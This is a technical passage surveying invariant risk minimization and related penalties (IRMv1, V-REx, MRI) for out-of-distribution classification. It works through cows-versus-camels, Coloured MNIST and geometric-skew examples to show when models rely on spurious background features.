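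Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, include a synthetic "cows versus camels" problem in which the trained models behave this way. Each picture consists of five animal features and five background features, and the animal features are about a hundred times smaller. Each of the three environments has 10,000 training pictures. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of them, respectively, and cows make up 30%, 50% and 70%. The first environment therefore has about 150 cows on sand. At test time, they shuffled the backgrounds among the pictures.

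The test errors of IRMv1 were 43%, 50% and 42% in the three environments. A classifier that used only the background would have the same error rates on the shuffled pictures, so the trained models had evidently learned little beyond the background. ERM was only slightly better, at 40%, 47% and 40%. An oracle, ERM trained on data with random backgrounds as well, made no errors, so the animal features were sufficient. Aubin and colleagues point out that relying on such small features requires large weights, which are hard to reach by gradient descent. When *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* repeated the test, IRM's average error was 45% with three environments and 46% with six.

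### New shapes make a guarantee impossible

The two-bit example extends to many features. The general model is

Y = I(w*·Z_inv) ⊕ N, X = S(Z_inv, Z_spu).

Z_inv contains the measurements of the shape, and Z_spu those of the background. I is 1 (a cow) when its argument is at least zero and 0 (a camel) otherwise. ⊕ N means that the label flips with probability q, which is below ½ and does not depend on shape or background. S is an invertible matrix that mixes all the measurements into the picture. The rule w* and the flip probability q are the same in every environment, while the distributions of shape and background can change arbitrarily. A method succeeds if its classifier has an error rate of q, the lowest possible, in every environment.

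Whether this is possible depends on each feature's support, the set of values it can take. A feature has support overlap if every value it takes in unseen environments also occurred in training, although the frequencies may change. In the two-bit example, raising the share of cows on sand from 10% to 90% preserves the background's support overlap, but a single cow on red rock breaks it.

Theorem 2 of the paper assumes that the training shapes are bounded and strictly separable, meaning that they all lie at least some distance c > 0 from the boundary between cows and camels. Under this assumption, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success if new environments can contain new shapes.

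This happens because a gap between the two groups leaves room for more than one boundary. Suppose the shape has two measurements, the flatness of the back (z₁) and the shortness of the neck (z₂). All training cows are close to (1, 1) and all training camels are close to (−1, −1). The rules "cow if z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0" and "cow if 3z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0" both fit these animals. For a new animal with a hump and a very short neck, at (−1, 2), the first sum is 1 and the second is −1, so the first rule labels it a cow and the second a camel. Both rules would have produced the same training data, and a deterministic algorithm returns the same classifier for the same data. That classifier is therefore wrong about this animal under at least one of the rules. Under that rule, its error rate in an environment with only such animals is 1 − q instead of q.

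Infinitely many boundaries fit in the gap, and an algorithm can be right about at most one of them. This argument doesn't depend on the background, so the theorem also holds for partially informative features if the shapes are strictly separable. The ambiguity comes from the gap between cows and camels, although a wide gap usually makes classification easier. The result is a worst case, since a classifier with the wrong boundary will still do well in a new country if few of the animals there fall between its boundary and the true one.

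### New backgrounds break ERM and IRM

Theorem 3 therefore assumes support overlap for the shape and addresses what happens to the background. It keeps the assumption that shapes are bounded and strictly separable, and adds the assumption that backgrounds are bounded in training.

If every combination of shape and background in the new environments also occurred in training, ERM and IRM both succeed. Their solutions have the lowest possible training error, so they agree with the true rule on every combination in the training data, and therefore on every combination in the new environments. Their solutions may still give weight to the background, as in the two-bit example, but this causes no errors.

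If the background can take new values, ERM and IRM both fail. The proof starts from the true rule w* and adds a small weight vector γ on the background. Every training shape has a score at least c away from zero. If every training background vector has length at most b, and γ has length at most c/(2b), the background changes the score by at most c/2. No training decision changes, so the error rate is still q in every training environment. The new classifier therefore solves ERM, and it also solves IRM because it is optimal in each environment separately. But a background far enough in the wrong direction reverses its answer.

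Here, "fail" means only that success is not guaranteed. Some solutions of ERM and IRM ignore the background and generalize perfectly, but neither objective ranks them above the others. The paper also states that no classifier with weight on the background can succeed once support overlap fails for the background, but the proof also assumes that the background can change without limit. If the only new background had the value −0.1, the classifier with weights 1 and 0.8 would still classify every animal correctly.

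The condition on combinations corrects an earlier version of the theory. The NeurIPS conference version of *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* requires only that shape and background satisfy support overlap separately, and the two-bit example shows why this is insufficient. If cows always stand on grass and camels always on sand in training, both shapes and both backgrounds have occurred, but a cow on sand has not. A classifier with weights 0.2 and 1 fits this training data perfectly but misclassifies a cow on sand. The later version excludes this case by requiring joint support overlap.

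Ahuja and colleagues earlier reached a similar conclusion about finite samples. They assume that the expected label given the whole picture is the same in all environments, and that every possible picture can occur in each environment. ERM and IRM then converge to the same ideal predictor. If there are many candidate predictors, the two methods also have nearly the same bounds on the number of samples they need. IRM has no advantage over ERM in this setting because its constraint does not exclude any predictor that matters.

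### Why regression is easier

Linear regression does not need support overlap. In the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, Y was X₁ plus noise and X₂ was Y plus noise, and ERM put nearly all its weight on X₂. Suppose X₂ is instead X₁ plus noise, which makes X₁ fully informative. The best weights on X₁ and X₂ are then exactly 1 and 0, whatever the variance of X₁. ERM learns these weights without comparing environments, and its predictions stay accurate even if an intervention fixes X₂ at one million.

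The difference comes from the loss. Squared error increases as soon as the weights move away from 1 and 0, so regression determines them exactly. The number of classification errors doesn't change until some picture crosses the threshold, so when there is a gap between the classes, a range of weights is equally good.

When the invariant features are only partially informative, ERM fails in regression as well, but IRM can succeed. Arjovsky and colleagues prove this for training environments that are numerous and varied enough. Their condition on variety involves only averages of products of the variables, and *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* shows in its appendix that bounded features can satisfy it. Training on data from a small region can therefore guarantee good predictions far outside it. This guarantee depends on the relation staying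 linear there, which no training data can confirm.

Using squared loss for classification solves the problem for the two bits, where the best linear fit gives shape a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0 as long as some cows stand on sand, but it does not solve the problem in general. Suppose the shape measurement is 1 or 3 for cows and −1 or −3 for camels, all equally common. A straight line cannot fit a label of +1 or −1 exactly at all four values, so using the background can reduce the error. If the background is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time, independently of the size of the shape measurement, the best linear fit gives the background a weight of 0.33 and shape a weight of 0.30. The fitted classifier then misclassifies a cow with shape 1 on sand, even though shape alone would classify every animal correctly.

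### Two ways to colour the same digits

Coloured MNIST has versions on both sides of the distinction. In the original by Arjovsky and colleagues, digits 0 to 4 have the preliminary label 0, and digits 5 to 9 have the preliminary label 1. The final label is the preliminary label, flipped with probability 0.25. The colour is the final label, flipped with probability 0.1 or 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. Because the colour depends on the final label rather than directly on the digit, it gives evidence about whether the label was flipped. Ahuja and colleagues call this version anti-causal because the colour is an effect of the label.

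They also built a version with covariate shift, where the distribution of the pictures changes but the distribution of the label given the picture does not. The labels have no noise. Each digit receives a random colour, and the coloured picture then enters the dataset with a probability that depends on whether colour and label match. In the first training environment, this probability is 0.9 for a match and 0.1 for a mismatch. It is 0.8 and 0.2 in the second, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the test environment. This selection makes colour and label correlated, although neither influences the other.

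Colour alone is equally reliable in both versions, but adding it to the digit has a different effect in each. The table shows these probabilities for pictures of high digits. "Matching colour" means the colour that usually accompanies the label 1 in training.

| | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with label, both versions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Anti-causal: P(label 1), high digit, matching colour | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
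| Anti-causal: P(label 1), high digit, other colour | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Covariate shift: P(label 1), high digit, either colour | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In experiments by Ahuja and colleagues, IRM did much better than ERM on the anti-causal version, where digit and colour together fail the invariance test. Neither method was clearly better on the covariate-shift version, where digit and colour together pass the test.

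A third version has a confounder. The colour depends on the noise in the label, so it helps show whether the label was flipped. If the two labels are equally common, the colour alone doesn't help predict the label, but combining it with the digit improves predictions. One of the colours indicates a flipped label with probability 0.75 in the first training environment, 0.57 in the second and 0.04 at test time. IRM's test error was 45%, compared with about 70% for ERM, so IRM did much better than ERM but barely better than guessing.

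Label noise matters more than the direction of causation, although the terms "anti-causal" and "covariate shift" suggest otherwise. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* uses a version with ten classes, one for each digit, in which the colour depends on the label. In the first training environment, each digit always has its own colour. In the second, it has that colour with probability 0.9 and a random one otherwise. At test time, all colours are random. The invariant features are still fully informative, because the digit alone determines the label. The same would be true in the version of Arjovsky and colleagues without its 25% label noise.

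On the ten-class version, ERM reached a test accuracy of 60% and IRM 61%, while an oracle trained on randomly coloured digits reached 99%. The paper presents this as the failure its theory predicts for fully informative features. However, the second training environment contains every combination of digit and colour, so joint support overlap holds and, by the first half of Theorem 3, ideal ERM and IRM solutions would succeed. Limited data or incomplete training is a more likely explanation, since only about 1,800 of the 40,000 training pictures have a colour that doesn't belong to their digit.

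*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports another test of IRM on coloured digits, with two labels and two colours for each label. One set-up had four environments, each with a fixed colour per label. The other had two environments that contained all the colours, in proportions of 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ERM in either set-up, while a greyscale baseline worked perfectly, so the digit's shape was enough to determine the label. If the two labels shared no colours, colour also determined the label during training, and changing the proportions would not have revealed that colour was spurious.

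### Are human-labelled pictures fully informative?

How much this matters for real pictures depends on a claim in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that most human-labelled datasets have fully informative invariant features. The paper gives no measurements to support the claim. It places the camera-trap pictures of *Recognition in Terra Incognita* in this category by assuming that the annotators did not need the background. Ahuja and colleagues more cautiously say only that human-labelled images may lack anti-causal variables.

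The claim is plausible for clear pictures. An annotator who can see the cow doesn't need to look at the grass, and any random labeling mistakes won't depend on it. If the animal is blurred, the annotator may use the background to decide. The paper treats this as a rare exception and classes such data as partially informative.

This exception may not help IRM, though. Suppose annotators write "cow" for every unrecognizable animal on grass and "camel" for every one on sand. The recorded label is then a fixed function of shape and background, so the two together still pass the invariance test in every country. Shape alone fails the test, because the share of unrecognizable animals labeled "cow" depends on how many of them stand on grass. The background has become a true invariant feature for predicting what annotators write. IRM could expose it only if annotators in different countries used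 the background differently.

A more important exception arises when the label contains information that the model's input lacks. An annotator may have identified a distant animal in a sharper picture, or the label may come from an ear tag. The shape in the model's input is then blurry while the label is correct, as in the earlier example where a cow-like shape on grass was a cow with probability 0.92 in one country and 0.96 in another. The camera-trap experiments in the paper use pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. If some animals are unrecognizable at that size, the background can add information about them, even if no annotator used it.

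The paper's other realistic dataset, made from COCO photographs, raises the same difficulty. It has ten classes of objects, and each object appears on its class's usual background colour with probability 0.8. The paper treats the dataset as fully informative, which is correct only if the object is always recognizable from its own pixels. Otherwise the colour helps to identify the class, as it helps to identify a flipped label in anti-causal Coloured MNIST.

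Asking annotators to label pictures with the background masked would show how often they rely on the background, but not what the model can recognize from the shape alone. A single dataset can also contain both clear and ambiguous pictures. Since practitioners usually do not know which case they have, the paper recommends combining IRM's constraint with one that compresses the representation.

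## Practical penalties that accept unstable features

The failures described so far would occur even if a method could impose IRM's constraint exactly. Practical methods replace the constraint with something easier to compute, and a model that relies on the background can satisfy the replacement while violating the original constraint.

### Errors that cancel

As λ grows without limit, IRMv1's penalty becomes a strict condition that the derivative of the loss with respect to the multiplier is zero in every environment. For squared loss and a predictor f, this gradient condition is

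E[f(X)²] = E[f(X)·Y] in every environment.

Invariance requires the average label to be v among all pictures for which the model predicts v, for every v in every environment. The weaker gradient condition only requires the errors, each weighted by its prediction, to average to zero. A prediction that is too high for cows on grass can therefore offset one that is too low for cows on sand.

Kamath and colleagues found a problem in which this happens. The shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The background disagrees with it 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. All three predictors below are weighted sums of shape and background, where shape is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand.

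| Predictor | Shape weight | Background weight | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM | 0.800 | 0 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Gradient condition | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

(Kamath and colleagues give ERM's test loss as 0.28, but the predictor they report has a loss of 0.30; the ranking is the same either way.) The gradient condition gives the background more weight than ERM does and has the highest test loss of the three. Increasing λ in IRMv1 moves the solution smoothly from the first row to the last, so a stronger penalty makes the predictor rely more on the background.

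The last predictor's errors cancel in both environments when weighted by frequency and by its output. For a cow-like shape on grass, it outputs 0.956, while the average label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. For a cow-like shape on sand, it outputs 0.294, while the averages are 0.385 and 0.500. In the first environment, shape and background agree in 74% of pictures, which contribute 0.74 × 0.0098 × 0.956 = 0.007 to the condition. The other 26% contribute −0.26 × 0.090 × 0.294 = −0.007.

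All three predictors choose between "cow" and "camel" by shape, so each is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. Their confidence, however, is inaccurate. In the test environment, a cow-like shape on grass is a cow only half the time, but an output of 0.956 corresponds to a probability of 98%.

### Why more environments do not remove the extra solution

Let a be the average product of shape and label, which is 0.8 here, and let bₑ be the average product of background and label in environment e. For weights w₁ on shape and w₂ on background, the gradient condition is

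w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂·a·bₑ = w₁a + w₂bₑ.

Subtracting the equations for two environments gives 2w₁w₂a = w₂. Either w₂ is zero, which gives IRM's predictor or one that always outputs zero, or w₁ = 1/(2a). In the second case, the terms containing bₑ cancel, leaving w₂² = ½ − 1/(4a²). The weights 0.625 and 0.331 therefore satisfy the condition for every bₑ, so adding more environments of this kind cannot exclude them.

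The choice between the remaining candidates then depends on the training loss. The extra solution has a loss of 0.25 − 0.165·bₑ, compared with 0.18 for IRM's predictor, so its loss is lower when the background disagrees with the label less than about 28% of the time. Adding a thousand more countries with rates below 28% would not change the choice. Adding a single country with a rate of 90% instead would change it, because the average rate over the three environments would rise to 45%, and the shape-only predictor has the lowest loss when the average is between 29% and 71%.

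Léon Bottou, a co-author of IRM, contributed this derivation. It also explains why IRMv1 has no such problem on the original coloured MNIST. The gradient condition admits the extra solutions only when the shape is reliable enough that a² > ½, which means that it disagrees with the label less than 14.6% of the time. In coloured MNIST the digit disagrees 25% of the time. But in this family w₂ is always smaller than w₁, so the extra solutions never change which animal the classifier predicts. Kamath and colleagues found the same kind of failure with logistic loss when the shape disagrees less than 7.7% of the time.

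In their experiments with neural networks, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although the calculation predicts that IRMv1 should be worse. They trained the networks on coloured MNIST with the frequencies of this example, using 100 random combinations of hyperparameters and training data for each method. When they selected models by performance on the training environments, both methods had a test loss close to that of always predicting zero. IRMv1 had clearly beaten ERM with the original frequencies, so the change removed its advantage but did not reverse it. IRMv1's disadvantage showed more clearly in a network that processed the greyscale digit and the colour in separate branches, which is closer to the two-bit problem. Real networks do not recognize every digit, and their training may not reach the best solution, so their results need not match the calculation exactly.

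A small penalty is poor evidence that a model is invariant. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports a case where IRMv1's penalty was close to zero but the model's predictions were not invariant.

### Invariant near the training data, ERM elsewhere

A flexible network can also behave invariantly on almost all the training pictures and use the background on all others. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this in Theorem 6.1. They keep their Gaussian model, in which the d_e background measurements have mean y·μ_e, but let the picture and the representation be non-linear functions of the features. For simplicity, suppose every background measurement has variance 1.

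The proof explicitly constructs the network's representation, using balls of radius √(ε·d_e), for some ε above 1, centered on each training mean μ_e and its opposite −μ_e. If a picture's background falls inside one of the balls, the representation outputs the shape and replaces the background with zeros. Otherwise, it outputs both. The final classifier uses ERM's weights for the background and the usual weights for the shape, so the model is identical to the optimal invariant predictor inside the balls and to ERM outside them.

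Nearly all training pictures fall inside, because the squared distance between a background and its mean is close to d_e when there are many measurements. The share outside is at most

p_ε = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

For d_e = 1000 and ε = 1.5, the exponent is −31.25 and p_ε is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. In a training set of a trillion pictures, this model would differ from the invariant one on fewer than 0.03 pictures on average. IRMv1's penalty on the model is proportional to p_ε², while any reduction in loss from using the background outside the balls is proportional to p_ε. The penalty therefore cannot outweigh such a reduction unless λ is enormous.

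Pictures from a new country can fall outside even if the country is not very unusual. If its mean is a distance D from a training mean, the squared distance of its backgrounds from that training mean is about D² + 1000. At D = 30 this is 1900, well beyond the squared radius of 1500. If each coordinate of the mean varies between countries with variance 1, the means of two countries are typically 45 apart, so the model would act like ERM in an ordinary new country. The theorem assumes a larger distance than this calculation needs. If, in addition, the background's correlation with the label is reversed strongly enough, and ERM's background weights worked reasonably well in every training environment, then by the theorem the error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small term.

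The model still classifies correctly when a familiar background appears with the wrong animal. For example, a cow on the sand where the training camels stood falls inside the ball around −μ_e, so the model does not use the sand. It can fail only when the cow stands on a background that was not in the training data.

The theorem proves that such a model exists and that its training objective is nearly the same as the invariant model's. It does not prove that gradient descent would find it, and the bound is weak when there are few background measurements. For d_e = 10 and ε = 1.5, the bound on the share outside is 73%. But in high dimensions the problem extends beyond IRMv1, because any penalty on predictions has the same value for two models that agree on every training picture. Only restrictions on the network or the way it learns could then favour the invariant model.

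### Features that never occur in two environments

IRM's constraint applies only to feature values that occur in more than one environment. Suppose the pictures from one country have only grass and sand behind the animals, and those from another have only streets and red rock. The background matches the animal 90% of the time in the first country, where cows are usually on grass, and 80% of the time in the second, where they are usually on streets. A single classifier can give the right probability for each of the four backgrounds, so it is optimal in both countries. The background therefore satisfies the constraint even though its reliability varies, because the two countries have no backgrounds in common.

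Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, focus on representations that identify the environment. Suppose cows make up 90% of the pictures in one country and 10% in another, and the rest show camels. A model that recognizes the country can answer "cow" in the first and "camel" in the second and be right 90% of the time. The model satisfies the invariance constraint because the countries share no feature value at which their labels could be compared. It also satisfies the gradient condition if it predicts 0.8 and −0.8, the average labels in the two countries when cows are labeled 1 and camels −1. If the animal's shape gives the right label only 75% of the time, IRM therefore selects the country over the shape.

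Their remedy adds a second penalty, which pushes the distribution of features within each class to be the same in all environments. A feature that identifies the country violates this requirement because its values differ between cows from different countries. One version of the penalty measures the difference between the distributions directly, with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. The other trains a second network to predict the environment from the features and the class, while the first network learns features that make this prediction fail.

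They tested this on a version of coloured MNIST with three colours. Label 1 makes up 90% of the first training environment, where it is usually green, and 10% of the second, where it is usually blue. Label 0 is usually red in both. When each usual colour appeared 80% of the time, test accuracy was 30% for ERM, 58% for IRM, and 67% or 70% for IRM with the extra penalty, depending on the version. A network given only greyscale digits reached 73%. The extra penalty without IRM reached at most 30%. When the usual colours appeared 90% of the time, IRM reached 49% with or without the extra penalty, so the penalty did not help where the shortcut was strongest.

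The argument about non-overlapping features is sound, but this dataset is a poor test of it. All three colours occur in both training environments, so colour cannot completely separate the environments. At the 90% setting, a green digit has label 1 with probability 0.99 in the first environment and 0.10 in the second, so an exact invariance test would reject colour. It would also reject the digit, because the digit's relation to the label changes with the class proportions, like that of the blurry shapes in the earlier example with nine cows to every camel. Guo and colleagues nevertheless describe this relation as invariant. They also tried balancing the classes, which would make the digit invariant, and IRM did no better. The exact constraint would then have favoured the digit, so this result points to a weakness in IRMv1 or its training.

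### What finite samples do to exact conditions

An exact condition can also be too strict. In the earlier example with three sampled environments, the shape's error rates differed by at most one percentage point, yet only the zero predictor satisfied the gradient condition, because any non-zero prediction based on shape alone would need a slightly different size in each environment.

A fixed λ avoids this. The predictor 0.5 × shape has a total squared derivative of about 0.00005 over the three environments, so its IRMv1 objective is lower than that of always predicting zero until λ reaches about 7,300. The total for 0.6 × background is 0.028, more than 500 times as much, because the background's disagreement rate ranges from 10.5% to 30.2%. A wide range of λ values therefore penalizes the background heavily while hardly affecting the shape.

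Kamath and colleagues found that the solutions for the exact and the sampled rates were similar at small λ, but as λ increased, the solution for the sampled rates jumped to zero. They suggest increasing λ at a suitable rate as the number of samples grows. However, this only brings IRMv1 closer to the gradient condition, which allows extra solutions. They would prefer to relax IRM's original constraint by letting the shared classifier be slightly worse than the best one in each environment, but they leave open how to compute this.

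For photographs, the original constraint is instead too weak. Two photographs are almost never identical, so if a representation keeps them all distinct, none of its values occurs in two samples. The constraint then excludes nothing, and even a network that memorizes its training pictures satisfies it. An exact constraint on a sample can be too strict or have no effect, depending on how coarsely the representation groups the pictures.

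### Penalties on differences between environments

Other penalties compare the environments directly. V-REx, for example, adds to the average loss λ times the variance of the risks Rₑ(f) across environments. In the two-bit problem of Kamath and colleagues, the risks are equal only if w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1/a = 1.25. Every predictor with w₁ = 1.25 has a loss of at least 0.28, so the best predictor with equal risks is IRM's, with a loss of 0.18. The extra solution is excluded because its risks, 0.15 and 0.17, are unequal.

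*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) notes that V-REx solves this problem on its own, but recommends IRMX, which combines V-REx with IRMv1. One reason is that V-REx gives a weak signal when the environments are similar. In an experiment on coloured MNIST, V-REx's performance dropped more sharply than IRMv1's as the colour's reliability in one environment approached its reliability in the other. Estimating the variance of the risks from small batches adds noise and weakens the signal further. In the two-bit problem, ERM's risks differ by only 0.011, so their variance is 0.00003, and λ must exceed about 800 before V-REx ranks IRM's predictor above ERM's.

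Equal risks can also be the wrong goal. Suppose the shape identifies the animal perfectly when it is visible, but bushes hide the animal in 20% of one country's pictures and 60% of the other's. A predictor that outputs the correct label when the shape is visible and zero when it is hidden satisfies IRM's constraint and has losses of 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying this predictor by a constant makes the losses equal only if the constant is 0 or 2, and either choice raises both losses to 0.5. Strict V-REx would therefore rule out every useful predictor based on shape.

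Comparing risks across environments can also help when IRM's constraint works as intended. Kamath and colleagues constructed a problem with two features that each have a constant relation to the label. IRM can use either feature but not both. The predictor based on the first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the predictor based on the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ depends on the environment and ranges from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses the second predictor, although in the worst environments it is hardly better than always predicting zero. V-REx would penalize that predictor because its loss varies across environments.

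Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the weakness of IRMv1 to how it compares environments. The original IRM constraint requires the average label for each prediction to be the same in every environment. IRMv1 replaces this with a gradient condition, which only requires the average product of prediction and label to equal the average squared prediction, and the average squared prediction can differ between environments. Their alternative, MRI, requires the average prediction for each label to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that the average product, E[f(X)·Y], be the same.

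In the two-bit problem, this quantity is w₁a + w₂bₑ, so it is equal in both environments only if w₂ = 0. MRI-v1 then selects IRM's predictor, with no extra solutions. It excludes the background even when the shape determines the label (a = 1), a case in which IRM's own constraint does not. For linear predictors, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 eliminates all spurious features if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the averages of spurious feature times label are in general position. MRI-v1 assumes that neither the label proportions nor the distribution of the invariant features changes between environments. It would reject the shape in the example with bushes, as V-REx would.

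Huh and Baidya compared the methods on coloured MNIST, where the digit matches the label 90% of the time. The colour matches it 100% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test. With an optimizer designed for constrained problems, IRMv1 reached a test accuracy of 91% and MRI-v1 90%. Their test losses were 0.47 and 0.29, compared with 0.24 for training on randomly coloured digits. IRMv1's reliance on colour therefore showed in its loss but not in its accuracy. The two-bit calculation would predict this, because the extra solution changes the confidence but not the decision. On camera-trap pictures from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, neither method was significantly better than ERM, which Huh and Baidya attribute to backgrounds that do not overlap between locations.

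None of these penalties avoids all the failures. In the example with 90% and 10% cows, V-REx and MRI-v1 both accept the feature that identifies the country, because predicting 0.8 in one country and −0.8 in the other gives both the same risk and the same average product of prediction and label. The full MRI condition and the remedy of Guo and colleagues both reject this feature. With the three sampled environments, no predictor that exactly satisfies V-REx or MRI-v1 does better than always predicting zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that V-REx also fails to rule out the model in Theorem 6.1, because the variance of the model's error rates is at most p_ε²/4. They also extend their linear results on too few environments to V-REx.

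### How a penalty removes a feature as its strength grows

These results concern which predictors a penalty accepts. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, ask how the weight on a shortcut changes as λ increases. They borrow a method from Landau's theory of phase transitions, which expands a magnet's energy for small values of its magnetization to describe how the magnetization disappears. They replace the energy with the training objective and the magnetization with the strength of the learned feature.

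In their simplest model, the weight on a feature is a product β = wθ of two parameters, as in a network with two layers, and training also penalizes large parameters with strength μ. The learned weight is

|β| = [|a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))]₊ / (m + λ₄γ).

Here a is the average product of feature and label, m is the average squared feature, and γ measures how much the feature varies between environments. The bracket counts as zero when it is negative. λ₂ and λ₄ are the strengths of penalties whose lowest-order terms in the parameters are quadratic and quartic, respectively. Increasing λ₂ eventually makes the bracket zero, so a finite penalty strength removes the feature. Increasing λ₄ only makes the denominator larger, so the weight shrinks but never reaches zero.

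Penalties on differences in the features' means belong to the first type, and V-REx and IRMv1 usually belong to the second. For example, suppose the only feature is the background that matches the label 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other. With μ = 0.1, V-REx gives it a weight of 0.6/(1 + 0.02λ), which is 0.6 at λ = 0, 0.2 at λ = 100 and still about 0.03 at λ = 1000.

The expansion also shows that V-REx and IRMv1 treat stable features differently. For small weights, the V-REx penalty is proportional to the variance of the feature's correlation with the label, so it is zero for a stable feature. The IRMv1 penalty is proportional to the average square of that correlation, so it initially discourages a stable shape as well as an unstable background and distinguishes them only through higher-order terms. As λ increases, these terms can make a feature's weight rise and fall, or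 drop suddenly.

Small networks trained on synthetic data, including a version built from MNIST, largely followed the predicted patterns, although the penalty strengths at which the changes occurred depended on the network. The penalties began to damage the stable features at lower strengths with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. The theory is most accurate for weights close to zero, so it describes how a shortcut's weight shrinks under a penalty better than it describes the extra solution of Kamath and colleagues, where the background keeps a weight of 0.331 however large λ becomes.

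## Why training gives the background weight when nothing forbids it

When shape determines the label, a classifier that uses only shape and many classifiers that combine shape and background are equally accurate in training, and the invariance condition permits all of them. The optimizer determines which one the model learns. It could produce the classifier that uses only shape, so we need a separate explanation for why trained models use the background.

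Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur looked for that explanation in deliberately easy tasks in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (2020). The shape determines the label, and its distribution is the same in every environment. The background is a separate input with only two values in training, and within each kind of animal it is unrelated to the shape. Each restriction rules out a simpler reason for failure, such as a blurry shape that would make the background useful for predicting the label.

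### Four kinds of picture and a puzzle

Let the shape x_inv be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let the background x_sp be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The background matches the animal in a fraction p of the training pictures, and the classifier predicts "cow" when w_inv·x_inv + w_sp·x_sp is positive. On data like these, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly turns the weights towards the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weight norm among those that score every cow at least 1 and every camel at most −1.

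Pictures with a matching background require w_inv + w_sp ≥ 1, and the others require w_inv − w_sp ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w_inv = 1 and w_sp = 0. The maximum-margin classifier therefore gives the background no weight even if p is 99.9%, because the classifier depends only on which pictures occur, not how often.

Nagarajan and colleagues trained a maximum-margin classifier on real images of handwritten digits, split into the same two classes as in coloured MNIST. They turned each image into 50,000 random features, enough for a linear classifier to separate the classes, and added one two-valued feature as the "background". At test time, this feature always indicated the wrong class. The more strongly it had matched the label in training, the less accurate the classifier was in the test, although the digits alone were enough to separate the classes.

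### Geometric skew: a few exceptions need less weight than many examples

The four-picture example leaves out the variety of real shapes. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm needed for a maximum-margin classifier grows with the number of training examples, for both digits and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but they observed the growth and did not derive it.

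Suppose most cows have a shape measurement of 1, but one odd-looking cow on grass has 0.01, and the camels mirror this with −1 and, for one odd camel on sand, −0.01. A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 100 to give the odd animals a margin of 1. The pictures with mismatched backgrounds contain only ordinary animals, for which a weight of 1 is enough. The cheapest solution uses the background to help with the odd animals and the shape to correct the mismatched pictures. It must satisfy

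0.01·w_inv + w_sp ≥ 1 and w_inv − w_sp ≥ 1,

and the smallest such weights are w_inv = 1.98 and w_sp = 0.98. Their norm is 2.2 instead of 100. This classifier makes no training errors and still recognizes an ordinary cow on sand, but it misreads any cow on sand whose shape measurement is below about 0.49.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in norms a geometric skew. Let w_min be the smallest shape-only weights that give a margin of 1 on the minority, the pictures with mismatched backgrounds, and let w_all be the smallest that do so on all pictures. With background values of ±1, their Theorem 1 bounds the background weight of the maximum-margin classifier:

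1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ w_sp ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1.

For a ratio of 0.01, the lower bound is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If the classifier gets an animal right with a margin of 1, changing the background to the other value then lowers the margin by at least 1.6, so the answer becomes wrong. The upper bound is 99 here, which is too loose to be informative, but it falls to zero as the ratio approaches 1. The lower bound is positive only for ratios below ¼, and the full theorem also requires the background signal not to be too faint. One step of the proof gives a tighter lower bound of about 1 − 2‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, or 0.98, which agrees with the example.

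The skew arises because a small minority is unlikely to include the rare shapes, even though every shape can occur on every background in these tasks. If training also included the oddly shaped cow on sand and the oddly shaped camel on grass, the maximum-margin weights would be 100 on shape and 0 on background. A stronger correlation between background and label makes the minority smaller, and so less likely to include these examples.

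### Evidence from networks and from a table of data

Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether the argument extends to neural networks by drawing coloured lines on CIFAR-10 images. In training, half the images had the line pattern assigned to their class, and the rest had one of the other patterns. When the lines no longer correlated with the classes at test time, the accuracy of a ResNet, a common image network, fell by about 10% or more. A network has no simple margin, so the researchers measured how far its weights moved from their starting values. That distance also grew with the number of images.

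In a second test, about 20 of the 18,000 training pictures of cats and dogs were greenish and the rest were bluish, regardless of the animal. On greenish test pictures, accuracy fell by about 20% or more. Colour had no correlation with the label, so checking colour against label would not have revealed the problem. Nagarajan and colleagues' explanation is that each picture appears in both the blue and the green channel, strongly in one and faintly in the other. Subtracting green from blue gives a normal image for a bluish picture and a negative for a greenish one. A pattern in this difference that indicates a cat in bluish pictures can therefore indicate a dog in greenish ones. Accuracy fell less when a tenth of the training pictures were greenish.

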